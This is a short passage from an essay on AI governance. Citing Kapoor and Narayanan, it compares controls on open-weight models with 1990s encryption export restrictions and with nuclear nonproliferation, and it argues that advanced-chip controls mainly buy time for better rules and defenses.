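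Encryption resembles open-weight models. In the 1990s the American government treated strong encryption software as a weapon and restricted its export. Kapoor and Narayanan recall in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that the government opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released such software, and that protesters printed encryption code on T-shirts. Foreign companies kept selling their own encryption products, and court rulings and executive action eventually reversed most of the controls. The restrictions probably delayed strong encryption in ordinary products, which left honest users less safe.

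One skilled programmer could write encryption software, whereas training a frontier model takes thousands of chips. A government therefore has a better chance of stopping a dangerous model before anyone publishes it than it had with encryption software. After publication, a model is about as hard to control as encryption software, and governments can mainly help society withstand the harm.

Nuclear weapons are the usual comparison for AI that could kill millions. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Only nine have them today, which is a considerable success, though Kapoor and Narayanan point out that it took decades of diplomacy, inspections and even military confrontation. Advanced chips are AI's nearest equivalent to the scarce material in a bomb. But training keeps getting more efficient, so a model of a given capability needs fewer chips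 over time, as if the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept falling. Chip controls could provide time to write better rules or strengthen defenses, and they would provide more of it now than in two years.
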